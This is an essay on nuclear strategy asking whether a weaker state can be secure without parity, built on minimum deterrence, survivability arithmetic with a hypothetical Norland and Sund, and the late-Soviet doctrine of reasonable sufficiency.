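# Minimum deterrence and reasonable sufficiency: can a weaker party have enough power without having equal power?

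## Enough power and equal power

Minimum deterrence and reasonable sufficiency are military doctrines based on the idea that a state can be secure without parity, meaning rough equality with its rival in weapons or forces. Under minimum deterrence, a state keeps only as many nuclear weapons as it needs to make retaliation unacceptable to an attacker. Under reasonable sufficiency, the Soviet doctrine from 1986 to 1991, forces were to be strong enough to repel an attack but not to launch a large offensive. Both doctrines raise the question of whether a party can have a floor of power, a level below which others cannot push it, however strong they become.

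Unequal arsenals are common. In *World nuclear forces*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads and the United States 3,700. China came next with 620, followed by France (290), Britain (225), India (190), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (perhaps 60). China is adding warheads faster than any other country, but even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of what Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The Chinese government says it aims to keep its arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires.

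Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have less than a sixth of the largest stockpile, so whether a smaller arsenal is enough is a practical question. These figures don't prove that it is, since Britain and France have the United States as an ally and some small arsenals don't face a large one. Equality also depends on what one counts. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads.

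### Two states and their weapons

Imagine two hostile states. Norland has 3,000 nuclear warheads and Sund has 200.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect losses greater than its gains. Sund deters Norland if Norland's leaders decide not to attack because they expect Sund's retaliation to outweigh anything they could win. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz separates this from defence. Sund could also fortify its border so strongly that an attack would obviously fail, and Norland might stay at home for that reason. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a force can be purely deterrent, with no ability to defend, or purely defensive, with no ability to punish. McCallion (2025), in *Grand strategy*, uses "deterrence" to cover both effective defence and threatened punishment. Waltz's narrower usage is more useful here because minimum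 deterrence works entirely by punishment, while reasonable sufficiency is mostly about defence.

A threat of punishment needs both means and will, and Norland has to believe that Sund has both. How firmly it has to believe this is disputed. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted the attacker to face certain suicide. His *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) defined American policy as the ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise attack. The strategist Bernard Brodie had argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that a good chance of retaliation is sufficient, or even a belief that there is a good chance. The difference matters a good deal for Sund, which can probably achieve a good chance of retaliation but may not be able to make it certain.

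A University of Illinois glossary lists three meanings of "first strike": using nuclear weapons first in a conventional war that is going badly, striking because an enemy attack seems imminent, and striking because an attack might become possible some day. The meaning that matters for Sund is the stricter one McNamara preferred, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. Norland could easily fire first, but it has a first-strike *capability* only if it can expect to eliminate Sund's ability to retaliate.

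Sund's protection against this is survivable retaliation, or second-strike capability, which is the ability to strike back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the most to distinguish this ability from merely possessing bombs. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. The bombs could deter only if the bombers could survive a Soviet first strike and reach their targets. Even with the bombers dispersed to ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater, Wohlstetter put the odds of any one of them surviving at about one in a million.

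He then set out six hurdles for any retaliatory force. Sund's force has to run for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. It has to survive the attack. Someone has to be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons then have to reach Norland, penetrate its air defences, and destroy targets that Norland may have sheltered or evacuated. Failure at any one of these hurdles leaves Sund with no deterrent, however large its stockpile. Norland can also study all six, exploit the weakest, and choose when to attack.

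Counterforce means targeting a rival's weapons rather than its cities. Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), who also count enemy leadership as a counterforce target, write in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence* that this was the dominant task of American strategic weapons for most of the Cold War. If Norland aims at Sund's missiles, it needs more warheads whenever Sund adds missiles. If Sund aims at Norland's missiles, it needs thousands of warheads. But if Sund aims only at things Norland could not bear to lose, the number of targets doesn't depend on the size of Norland's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues propose power plants and refineries, though they calculate that a dozen typical weapons could cause more than a million casualties even with targets chosen to avoid cities.

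### Absolute and relative floors

There are two quite different ways in which Sund could have "enough". Write *S* for Sund's force and *N* for Norland's.

With an absolute floor, Sund is safe as long as *S* is at least *K*, a fixed amount that does not depend on Norland's strength. With a relative floor, Sund is safe as long as *S* is at least *f* × *N*, a fixed fraction of Norland's strength, where *f* is between zero and one. Parity is the limiting case in which *f* equals one.

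Suppose, purely for illustration, that *K* is 200 units of force and *f* is one third:

| Norland's force | Sund needs, under parity | Sund needs, under a relative floor of one third | Sund needs, under an absolute floor of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 200 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

In the top row the two floors have the same value, so an observer who saw only that row, with Sund secure at 200, could not tell which kind of floor was protecting it. The floors differ when Norland grows. This is a reason for some caution with historical evidence, since a long peace between rivals whose relative strength hardly changed is compatible with either kind of floor.

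Advocates of minimum deterrence claim that the nuclear force a state needs does not depend on the size of its enemy's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues argue that under such a policy the United States would no longer aim at enemy nuclear forces, so the size of its arsenal would not depend on the number or technical characteristics of enemy weapons. Brodie had earlier thought it would make "relatively little difference" if one side had more bombs, provided that retaliation was assured. McNamara's standard was much more demanding, but he also did not base it on the size of the Soviet arsenal. He based it on damage to Soviet society, which he thought 400 delivered warheads would achieve.

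Defensive doctrines, including reasonable sufficiency, claim a relative floor. They reason from the security dilemma, the tendency of steps that make one state safer to make others less safe. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over offence, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. If holding ground is easier than taking it, Sund can hold with fewer soldiers than Norland sends, and *f* falls below one by an amount that depends on the size of the defender's advantage. It doesn't fall to zero, because an army that can stop three times its own number is still in trouble against thirty times its number.

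The problem Wohlstetter found in the journalist's ten bombers also complicates the absolute floor. Minimum deterrence fixes the damage that Sund must be able to do, and so roughly the number of warheads that must *arrive*, but the number Sund must own depends on how many Norland can destroy or intercept. The claim by Kristensen and colleagues is therefore safe when applied to what Sund needs to target, but less safe when applied to whether Sund's missiles would survive, because Norland's missiles can still hit them even if Sund doesn't target Norland's.

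The *kind* of thing Norland adds therefore matters more than the amount. Waltz compares missiles with battleships. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its heavier guns and longer range made older battleships obsolete, because battleships have to fight each other. Missiles don't, so if Norland builds a thousand better ones and points them at Sund's cities, Sund's old missiles are as frightening as before. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. Wohlstetter's second hurdle adds another, an attack that finds and destroys the retaliatory force before it launches. The floor moves only if one of these happens, in which case *K* rises as Norland improves and the absolute floor begins to behave like a relative one.

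### When one side pulls far ahead

As long as Sund and Norland grow at about the same pace, Sund doesn't need to know which kind of minimum applies to it. Suppose instead that Norland's economy and research grow tenfold in a decade while Sund's barely grow.

If an absolute floor holds, Sund can tolerate inequality above it. Norland will be richer and will get its way more often, but it still cannot attack without losing more than it would gain. Sund should therefore spend its money on keeping its own force hidden, in communication and able to get through Norland's defences, rather than on matching Norland's warheads. If every floor is relative, these measures will not protect Sund for long. By assumption it cannot grow as fast as Norland, so it must borrow strength from allies or persuade Norland to accept limits. Its safety then depends on limits to the gap. States sometimes agree to such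 limits, but they can lapse. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

Analysts disagree about how much a minimum nuclear arsenal protects. Kristensen and colleagues argue that nuclear weapons should be used to deter only nuclear attack, and they list cases where a nuclear arsenal failed to deter anything else, including China's entry into the Korean War and the Falklands War. Waltz came to think that nuclear weapons deter much more. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his later work, reports his view that they also cancel out conventional superiority, because the stronger army can never be sure that its advance won't bring a nuclear reply. If Kristensen and colleagues are right, Sund could be safe from annihilation and still lose a province in a conventional attack.

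The other concerns timing, because a floor doesn't help a state that has not reached it yet. Waltz himself notes that when the weaker of two countries is gaining, the stronger may be tempted to strike before its advantage disappears, and that a nuclear state might want to destroy a hostile country's force while that force is still small. Sund could well be in the most danger while it is building its 200 warheads.

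Concern about technological leads is as old as this problem. Brodie expected that one or several countries would far outstrip the rest in rockets, and that this could give them an enormous lead in the use of atomic bombs. He added that the lead might stop mattering once everyone had reached "a certain common level". Today the concern is an AI lead, meaning a large advantage of one state over its rivals in AI and in the research and production that AI speeds up. Such a lead could make Norland richer without weakening Sund's deterrent, or it could make the hurdles Wohlstetter listed harder for Sund to clear. It is hard for outsiders to establish how far nuclear forces already use AI. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many nuclear command and communication systems. They report a general assumption that it is used there mostly for support, such as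 predictive maintenance and training simulators, and not for targeting or launch decisions.

### The main positions

Waltz takes the boldest position. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, in The National Interest, quotes him as writing that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one" and that comparisons of force are irrelevant once no state can count on disarming another. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz concluded that nuclear weapons offer the states that have them security at a reasonable cost.

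Cimbala and Korb (2024) defend a more cautious version, in which Russia and the United States would negotiate arsenal reductions that still leave each able to retaliate.

Supporters of defensive doctrines, including the Soviet reformers of the late 1980s, argue that a state can safely have less military power than its rival if its forces are good at repelling an attack and visibly poor at launching one.

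Defenders of parity reply that no responsible American leader in the Cold War ever accepted being heavily outmatched, and that this policy kept the peace. *10 Reasons Why Minimum Nuclear Deterrence Is A Bad Idea*, in The National Interest, makes this argument. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified American documents, also finds that neither superpower wanted to be in an "inferior" position and that both sought an advantage.

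McNamara took a harsher view of small arsenals in his 1962 *No Cities* speech. He warned that a weak national force aimed at an enemy's cities might fail to deter and might even invite a pre-emptive attack.

Wohlstetter's position differs somewhat from all of these. He thought deterrence was feasible and that matching weapons was the wrong way to achieve it, but that maintaining a force able to strike second would take constant and expensive effort.

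John Mearsheimer, a political scientist who expects great powers to keep competing for dominance, is less sure than Waltz that nuclear weapons guarantee a state's security. Krieger and Roth trace the two men's wider disagreement to this difference. In their account, Waltz came to regard the bomb as an absolute guarantee against conquest, which lets a state be content with what it has, while Mearsheimer's doubts about that guarantee help explain why he thinks states will still try to eliminate their rivals.

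## Minimum deterrence: why a small force may be enough

Within the American government, admirals made the fullest early case for minimum deterrence. In the late 1950s the US Navy was developing Polaris, a ballistic missile launched underwater from nuclear submarines. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, believed that about 40 of these submarines could provide most of the deterrent against the Soviet Union, supported by a limited number of bombers and land-based missiles. The Navy called this "finite deterrence", after the finite list of targets the submarines would threaten. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009) collects the declassified papers, which are still a good statement of the doctrine, partly because the admirals had to defend it against an Air Force that wanted far more weapons.

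### A finite list of targets

The Air Force wanted to aim mainly at Soviet bombers, missiles and bases. Burke's staff thought this made little sense for a country that did not intend to strike first, because after a Soviet attack American warheads would hit bases that the bombers and missiles had already left. The U.S. Navy's *Views on Adequacy of U.S. Deterrent/Retaliatory Forces* (1959), a memorandum that Burke sent to his admirals, concludes that destroying the enemy's nuclear forces would in effect require a surprise attack, as well as perfect intelligence about where those forces were.

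Targeting military forces also had no natural limit, since an enemy can keep adding targets, including decoys. The U.S. Navy proposed instead to threaten the Soviet government, the Communist Party's control structure and the main industries, a list that would not grow with the Soviet arsenal.

An enemy can also make its existing targets harder to destroy. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) gives the example of a moderately accurate American missile that might have a good chance of destroying a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but almost no chance once the Soviet Union had strengthened the silo to withstand 2,000.

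Early in 1960 President Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, which was "sufficient to destroy all of Russia". He asked why the country also needed other missiles, bombers and overseas bases. By his account, he was told that this was someone else's problem. Forty Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each would carry 640, nearly three for each of the 232 targets, leaving a margin for submarines in port or in transit. The first unified American war plan, which the Air Force's Strategic Air Command dominated, aimed over 3,200 weapons at more than a thousand targets.

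Burke cared more about hiding the force than about its size. The Navy thought land bases would become extremely vulnerable as the Soviet Union acquired missiles, and that only concealment and mobility together could protect the retaliatory force. A hidden force gives leaders time. If they see ambiguous signs of an attack, they don't have to choose between launching on what may be a false alarm and losing their missiles on the ground. Hiding the force also saves money. Burke told a Senate committee in January 1959 that retaliatory forces were insurance but "we cannot afford to overinsure", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *State Of Mutual Intimidation*. He wanted to keep enough money for limited wars, of which the Navy had counted 18 since 1945.

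The Navy was arguing for its own submarines, just as the Air Force was arguing for its own bombers and missiles. Even under finite deterrence, part of the American requirement would still have depended on Soviet forces for a time, because the Navy also wanted to target Soviet bomber bases until both sides had large numbers of concealed or mobile missiles.

McNamara rejected the doctrine in 1961. He thought a finite force could not hit the Soviet military targets that mattered after an attack, and would not do enough to deter aggression against allies. He still approved 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly Burke's number, and later settled on 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles.

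### Why extra weapons add little

A 1957 Navy report by Admiral Roy Johnson's planning group based deterrence on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". It estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. The share is more than a tenth because the first weapons fall on the largest cities, and later ones on smaller places or ruins.

McNamara's systems analysts later estimated what American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union. The first two rows below come from the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on a 1971 book by two of these analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith. McNamara used the same figures in his public statements to Congress. The last row comes from Burr's summary of a 1964 memorandum from McNamara to President Johnson.

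| Warheads delivered (about one megaton each) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | nearly 30% | almost 75% |

The 1964 memorandum measured industry differently, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others, but the general pattern is clear. The first hundred warheads destroy more than half of Soviet industry, the second hundred add 13 percentage points, and the next two hundred add very little. Deaths level off more slowly. Someone who thinks Soviet leaders cared mainly about industry will therefore conclude that fewer warheads are enough than someone who thinks they cared about total deaths.

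These estimates measure physical damage, but minimum deterrence also assumes that the prospect of losing even a few cities is enough to stop leaders. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued this in his 1969 article "To Cap the Volcano". He thought any leader would recognise in advance that bringing one hydrogen bomb down on one of the country's own cities would be a catastrophic blunder, and that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". Bundy didn't believe that a real government would find it useful to distinguish 50 million deaths from 80 million, as analysts might.

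Bundy had taken part in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Henry Kissinger later recalled, in an interview that Leitenberg quotes, that the Soviet Union then had 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons and the United States about 2,000. Yet the Air Force could not guarantee that an air strike would destroy every missile in Cuba, and in Burr's reading, the chance that even one would survive was enough to deter the strike. This is good evidence that a handful of weapons can stop a much stronger state from attacking, but weaker evidence that superiority makes no difference, since the United States still blockaded the island and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

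Like Waltz, Jervis came to think that extra weapons add little, and his later work on nuclear strategy emphasized whether a state could protect itself. If Sund can land 100 warheads on Norland after any attack, Norland is just as exposed with 5,000 warheads as with 500, so the extra 4,500 give it no added safety to use in bargaining. Supporters also put the point more crudely as "you can't blow a man's brains out twice", according to the February 1959 magazine edition of Wohlstetter's essay.

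### The arithmetic of a minimum force

The size of a minimum force follows from a short calculation. Let *N* now stand for the number of warheads that Sund owns, *s* for the share that survives Norland's first strike, and *p* for the share of the survivors that gets through to the target. *K* now counts the warheads that must arrive. Sund has a minimum deterrent if

*N* × *s* × *p* ≥ *K*

and the smallest force that satisfies this is *N* = *K* / (*s* × *p*).

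Suppose Sund takes Bundy's ten cities as its standard, so *K* is 10. If half its warheads survive and 80% of those get through, it needs 10 / (0.5 × 0.8), or 25 warheads. If only one in twenty survives, it needs 10 / (0.05 × 0.8), or 250. Sund's aims and the damage it threatens are the same in both cases, but it needs ten times as many warheads in the second because each is a tenth as likely to survive.

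The result is an average. If each of the 25 warheads independently has a 40% chance of arriving, fewer than ten will arrive about two times in five. To be 95% sure that at least ten arrive, Sund would need about 36. The chances are rarely independent, however. If Sund keeps all its warheads on one submarine, *s* is either one or zero, and extra warheads on the same submarine won't help. The Navy wanted several kinds of weapon for a related reason, in case a Soviet breakthrough made one of them ineffective.

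The Pentagon made a similar calculation in dollars. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara imagined a missile force just large enough for its task and estimated the cost of the extra missiles needed if the force performed worse than expected. That cost, evidently in billions of dollars, was 0.8 at 80% of expected effectiveness, 2.0 at 60%, 4.5 at 40% and 12.0 at 20%. The formula gives almost exactly these figures for a force that initially costs $3 billion. At 20% effectiveness, the country needs five such forces, so it has to buy four more.

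Norland's arsenal doesn't appear in the formula. This is the mathematical case for an absolute floor, but it holds only while *s* and *p* don't depend on Norland's strength. A cost comparison in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, prepared for the 1968 budget, shows how much this condition matters. The figures are ten-year costs, in millions of dollars, per thousand pounds of missile payload.

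| | On alert and reliable | Surviving a light Soviet attack | Surviving a heavy Soviet attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II, in fixed silos | 6.2 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3, on submarines | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

Dividing the costs gives the survival rates that McNamara must have assumed. About 90% of the Minuteman payload on alert survives the light attack and about 10% survives the heavy one, while the Polaris payload on alert at sea survives both. Per unit of payload on alert, Polaris costs five times as much as Minuteman before an attack, but per unit that survives the heavy attack, it costs half as much. With silos, the Soviet Union could raise the American requirement ninefold by attacking harder, so *N* would rise with Soviet strength even though *K* stayed the same. With submarines, a heavier attack made no difference as long as the Soviet Union could not find them. Burke told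 the Senate in 1961 that it could not, and that he knew of no research likely to change this. Wohlstetter's objection that a retaliatory force may not survive at all amounts to a claim that *s* is much lower than people suppose.

The share that gets through can depend on the rival too. Suppose Norland builds 50 interceptors that each stop one warhead, and Sund loses no other warheads in flight. Sund then needs 60 surviving warheads to land ten. If half of its force survives, it must own 120 warheads rather than 20, and each further interceptor adds two to that total. McNamara noted that missile defences also force the attacker to load its missiles with decoys and other penetration aids, which take up room that could have held warheads.

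### How much damage to threaten

*K* is the hardest term to establish, because it depends on what another government would find unbearable. The table below applies the formula to several standards, assuming that 80% of the surviving warheads get through and that each target on the Navy's list requires one warhead.

| Standard | Warheads that must arrive | Force needed if half survive | Force needed if one in twenty survives |
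|---|---|---|---|
| One city (Bundy's "blunder") | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Ten cities (Bundy's "disaster") | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| The Navy's list of 1960 | 232 | 580 | 5,800 |
| McNamara's yardstick of 1965 | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Some later proposals for a finite force also allowed many warheads. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) proposed a force with enough 100-kiloton warheads to aim several at every American and Soviet city with more than 50,000 inhabitants. Each warhead could destroy an urban area of about 100,000 people.

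McNamara's standard, which he called "assured destruction", was far above a minimum. It required the United States to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after absorbing a surprise attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Enthoven and Smith described this as McNamara's judgment, which two presidents accepted and Congress did not dispute. He probably took into account the point beyond which more warheads would add much less damage, since he conceded in 1965 that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required. By his analysts' figures, 200 delivered warheads would have met the standard, but he based his cost calculations on 400.

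The actual force was much larger still, with more than 2,200 weapons on alert by 1967. McNamara explained that a planner had to assume the worst plausible case, a simultaneous enemy attack on everything, including the retaliatory forces and their commanders. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* adds that the force had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union, China and communist Europe "either singly or in combination", and also to limit damage to the United States by attacking enemy forces. These further tasks make the size of the force depend on the rival again, which a finite target list avoids. McNamara later changed his mind and wrote in 1986 that 500 warheads or fewer were enough.

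Britain and France settled on much lower standards, for different reasons. British planners judged that Moscow was what the Soviet leadership could least bear to lose. Under this "Moscow criterion", Britain had enough if it could count on destroying Moscow by itself, which makes *K* very small. But Moscow was also the city that the Soviet Union was working hardest to defend. McNamara expected it to have 16 to 32 interceptor launchers by 1967 or 1968. A British government that held to the criterion therefore had to keep its missiles able to get through whatever defences the Soviet Union built there.

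French strategists reasoned from what an attacker could gain. Conquering France was worth less than conquering the United States, so less damage would outweigh the benefit, and France could deter the Soviet Union without being able to destroy it. French governments call their standard "strict sufficiency", meaning the lowest level of force that can still do unacceptable damage, with no attempt to match anyone else's. On this reasoning, *K* rises if the attacker has more to gain, but not if it acquires more warheads. Both countries have since adjusted their forces as threats changed.

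A low *K* saves money, but it leaves less room for misjudging the other side. An official American study completed at the end of the Eisenhower administration sharply criticized counterforce, but also found that minimum deterrence did not make a credible enough threat.

### The 311-weapon proposal

In 2010 an Air Force colonel and two academics at Air Force schools proposed that the United States reduce its arsenal to 311 weapons. They made the proposal in *Remembrance of Things Past* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub 2010, reprinted in 2016) and explained the number later in 2010 in *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub 2010). They wanted to keep the American "triad" of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers because it complicates an attacker's task. Their total consisted of 100 Minuteman missiles at two locations, 192 missiles on eight submarines, and 19 B-2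 bombers.

So they chose a sensible-looking force and then argued that it could do more than enough, rather than deriving 311 from a list of targets. In theory, they say, the smallest deterrent is two weapons, one that the enemy might destroy and one that it knows it can't. As their worst case they assume a surprise attack that destroys half the force, which leaves more than 150 weapons. But a worse attack is possible under their own plan, because four of the eight submarines would be in port at any time. An attack that destroyed those four, every silo and every bomber would leave 96 missiles, or 31% of the force. If 80% of these got through, 77 would arrive. That would be easily enough if Bundy was right about ten cities, since *s* could fall to about 4% before fewer than ten arrived on average. It would fall far short of McNamara's standard, which 311 weapons could not meet even if every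 one of them arrived.

Critics said that fewer weapons would cover fewer targets, that a small force would depend on too few suppliers, and that it could not protect allies. Forsyth and colleagues reply that covering more targets matters for winning a nuclear war rather than for deterring one. On suppliers, they point out that the government owns the weapons complex and would need the same physical plant to make ten weapons or a thousand. The objection about allies troubles them less than it troubles most American strategists, because they doubt that it is always wise to promise to fight a nuclear war for another country. For a government that wants to make that promise, the difficulty of protecting allies is a real drawback of their proposal.

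Forsyth and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their arithmetic. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the war stayed small, though Forsyth and colleagues call it a close call. Both arsenals were new and small, so the war is little evidence of how a small force would deter a large one. China is a better example, because it built up its conventional forces for years with far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, and neither used force to stop it. But both have also let many countries that have no nuclear weapons build up their armies without attacking them, so China's arsenal may not be why they held back.

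The three also concede a point that fits badly with the rest of their case. If deterrence failed, they write, a state would need enough weapons for a second strike against its most dangerous opponent, and 25 years earlier that had meant thousands. They attribute the change to what leaders have learned from the spread of small arsenals. But if the United States did need thousands in 1985, when the Soviet Union could threaten so much of its land-based force, then the number it needed depended on its rival's forces.

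## Reasonable sufficiency: the late-Soviet case for giving up parity

Minimum deterrence applies only to nuclear weapons. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union adopted a broader version that also covered its armies in Europe. On 25 February 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the 27th Congress of the Communist Party that the country stood for limiting military potential to "reasonable sufficiency". He didn't explain how much that was, and Soviet civilians and generals argued about it until the country broke up in 1991.

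Both American and Soviet leaders had spoken of sufficiency before Gorbachev. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can Soviets Accept ‘Sufficient’ Forces?*, the Nixon administration used the word because it didn't want to commit itself to numerical parity in arms talks. Scott, a former American air attaché in Moscow, quotes Leonid Brezhnev in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR’s “Defensive” Doctrine* (1988) as telling the congress of 1966 that Soviet forces were "fully sufficient to crush any aggressor". Scott saw no real difference between that phrase and "reasonable sufficiency". But the aim of crushing any aggressor can always justify more weapons, so whether the new phrase implied a limit on Soviet forces depended largely on whether Gorbachev had a smaller aim in mind.

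### The Berlin declaration

In Soviet usage, a military doctrine was official policy with the force of law. Its political side covered which wars the state expected and why it would fight them, and its "military-technical" side covered how it would fight. In May 1987 the leaders of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, adopted a new doctrine in Berlin. East Germany's representative at the United Nations circulated the text there (Ott, 1987, *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*). The leaders promised never to start military action unless attacked, never to use nuclear weapons first, and to keep their forces within "the limits sufficient for defense". They wanted both alliances in Europe to reduce their armies until neither could launch a surprise attack or any other offensive.

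In the same text they called the existing parity "a decisive factor for preventing war". They did not want more security than other countries and would not accept less. They objected to parity at ever higher levels, which in their experience had not made anyone safer. So the official doctrine never abandoned equality, though it called for fewer weapons. The argument that the Soviet Union could do without equality came mainly from civilian analysts.

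Even so, the declaration was a large change. A Soviet officers' handbook of 1971 had described the country's doctrine as offensive, and older definitions dealt with the nature of a future war and how to fight it. Kipp (1990) points out in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* that Dmitry Yazov, the new defence minister, put the prevention of war first when he defined doctrine in July 1987. The political leadership also allowed public debate on the subject for the first time, according to Stanley's 1992 thesis on the Soviet navy, *Assessing the Impact of "Reasonable Sufficiency" on the Structure and Missions*.

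The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about its own offensive plans. Legro (1989), in *Soviet crisis decision-making and the Gorbachev reforms*, describes how they could have turned a crisis into a war. NATO intended to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war, so Soviet commanders planned to destroy those weapons early on. NATO, expecting this, would want to disperse them as soon as a crisis began, and Soviet commanders would want to attack before NATO could do so. A Soviet army that plainly could not mount a deep offensive would give both sides less reason to hurry.

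### The civilian case against matching

Vitaly Zhurkin, a deputy director of Moscow's Institute for US and Canadian Studies, made the best-known civilian case for reasonable sufficiency with Sergei Karaganov and Andrei Kortunov. They published it in several articles in 1987 and 1988, including one in *Kommunist*, the party's theoretical journal, which officers and officials had to read.

Kortunov told Spencer (1994), in *Andrei Kortunov (political expert, USA/Canada Inst), 1994*, that many Soviet generals had started their careers in the Second World War and still feared something like the German invasion of 1941. The three analysts began by comparing the Soviet position in 1941 with that in 1985. They concluded that it had improved immensely, militarily, politically and economically, and that the country no longer needed forces designed to meet an invasion on that scale. To get this argument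 into print, they combined it with a more orthodox one, that the West was using the arms race to exhaust the Soviet economy. If so, matching every Western weapon would help the West do it.

The Soviet missile buildup in Europe is a good example of how arming could backfire. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy a new medium-range missile, the SS-20. NATO responded by putting American missiles in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union then put more of its own in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union ended up with more missiles, but it also faced American ones that hadn't been there at the start. Some Soviet scholars had protested against the SS-20 in the early 1970s, according to *Soviet Military Strategy Towards 2010* (McConnell, 1989), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute.

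The way the dispute ended made Kortunov more suspicious of parity. For years Soviet officials had insisted that removing all these missiles would ruin the balance. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which did remove them, and nothing terrible happened. The generals then maintained that parity had not suffered. Kortunov distrusted a balance that could survive the loss of a whole class of weapons. He and a colleague also looked for a military reason to build aircraft carriers like the American ones and found none.

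Karaganov went further, telling Spencer and Kalinin (1992), in *Sergei Karaganov (political analyst), 1992*, that the idea of parity was "phony from the beginning to the end". By his account, Soviet officials announced parity in the early 1970s, when the West was ahead in nuclear weapons, and kept announcing it as the United States widened the gap by putting several warheads on each missile. In 1978 they claimed parity in Europe-based nuclear forces although the West had an overwhelming lead, while NATO complained of Soviet superiority. If governments could be so wrong about the balance without a war, it is hard to believe that an exact balance kept the peace. A defender of parity could answer that leaders only had to *believe* they were roughly equal.

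Soviet generals also used claims about the military balance to argue for more money. In an anecdote that Legro repeats, Nikita Khrushchev told President Eisenhower in 1959 that his generals got extra funds by predicting that the country would fall behind without them. Civilians could not easily check such predictions because the General Staff kept the military data to itself. Kortunov and his colleagues had to use Western figures for Soviet forces, and the generals then dismissed them as amateurs.

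Georgy Arbatov, the institute's director, belonged to the Palme Commission, an international panel that argued for "common security", the idea that rivals cannot make themselves safe at each other's expense. Karaganov credited him with bringing many of the commission's ideas to Moscow. Arbatov's son Aleksei, an arms-control specialist, wanted a selective policy and complained that too much money went on forces in Europe and Asia and on competing with Western navies. He cared most about the strategic nuclear balance, which he wanted to maintain "whatever the cost". His argument against matching the West in everything is therefore hardly a case for giving up parity.

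A government could not use these arguments to work out how large its army should be. When Spencer asked Karaganov whether he had ever tried to specify how much was enough, he called the exercise stupid. He said reasonable sufficiency was "never a concept" and that he had used it as leverage to change policy. Kortunov was equally frank that he had combed Gorbachev's vague speeches, and even Lenin, for phrases that would support conclusions he had already reached. This doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but it means the civilian case was better at showing that the Soviet Union had too much military power than at showing how much would be sufficient.

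As a rough comparison, Karaganov said that a country can't defend itself with one division against ten armies but could with two armies against four or five. For Sund and Norland, that would put the floor at 40 to 50% of the stronger side's forces. He added that everything depended on geography, the people fighting and the kind of war, so he would not have wanted anyone to use the comparison as a rule.

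### Kursk and the four models

Andrei Kokoshin, another deputy director of the institute, and Valentin Larionov, a retired general, tried to describe how a defensive army would fight. Larionov had helped write *Military Strategy* (1962), the standard Soviet work on nuclear war, so officers could not easily dismiss him as an amateur.

In 1987 Kokoshin and Larionov published an article on the Battle of Kursk. In the summer of 1943 the Soviet high command expected a German attack near Kursk and chose to wait for it behind deep defences. The attack failed, and the Soviet counterattack grew into a general offensive that eventually reached Germany. They used the battle to show that an army could deliberately begin on the defensive and still win, which was a useful precedent to offer officers with a strong tradition of attacking.

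But Kursk is poor evidence that a weaker side can hold out. The Soviet army there chose to defend even though it had more men and tanks than the German one. An army that can absorb an attack and then launch a counteroffensive on that scale can also invade its neighbour unprovoked, so NATO would have had little reason to find it reassuring.

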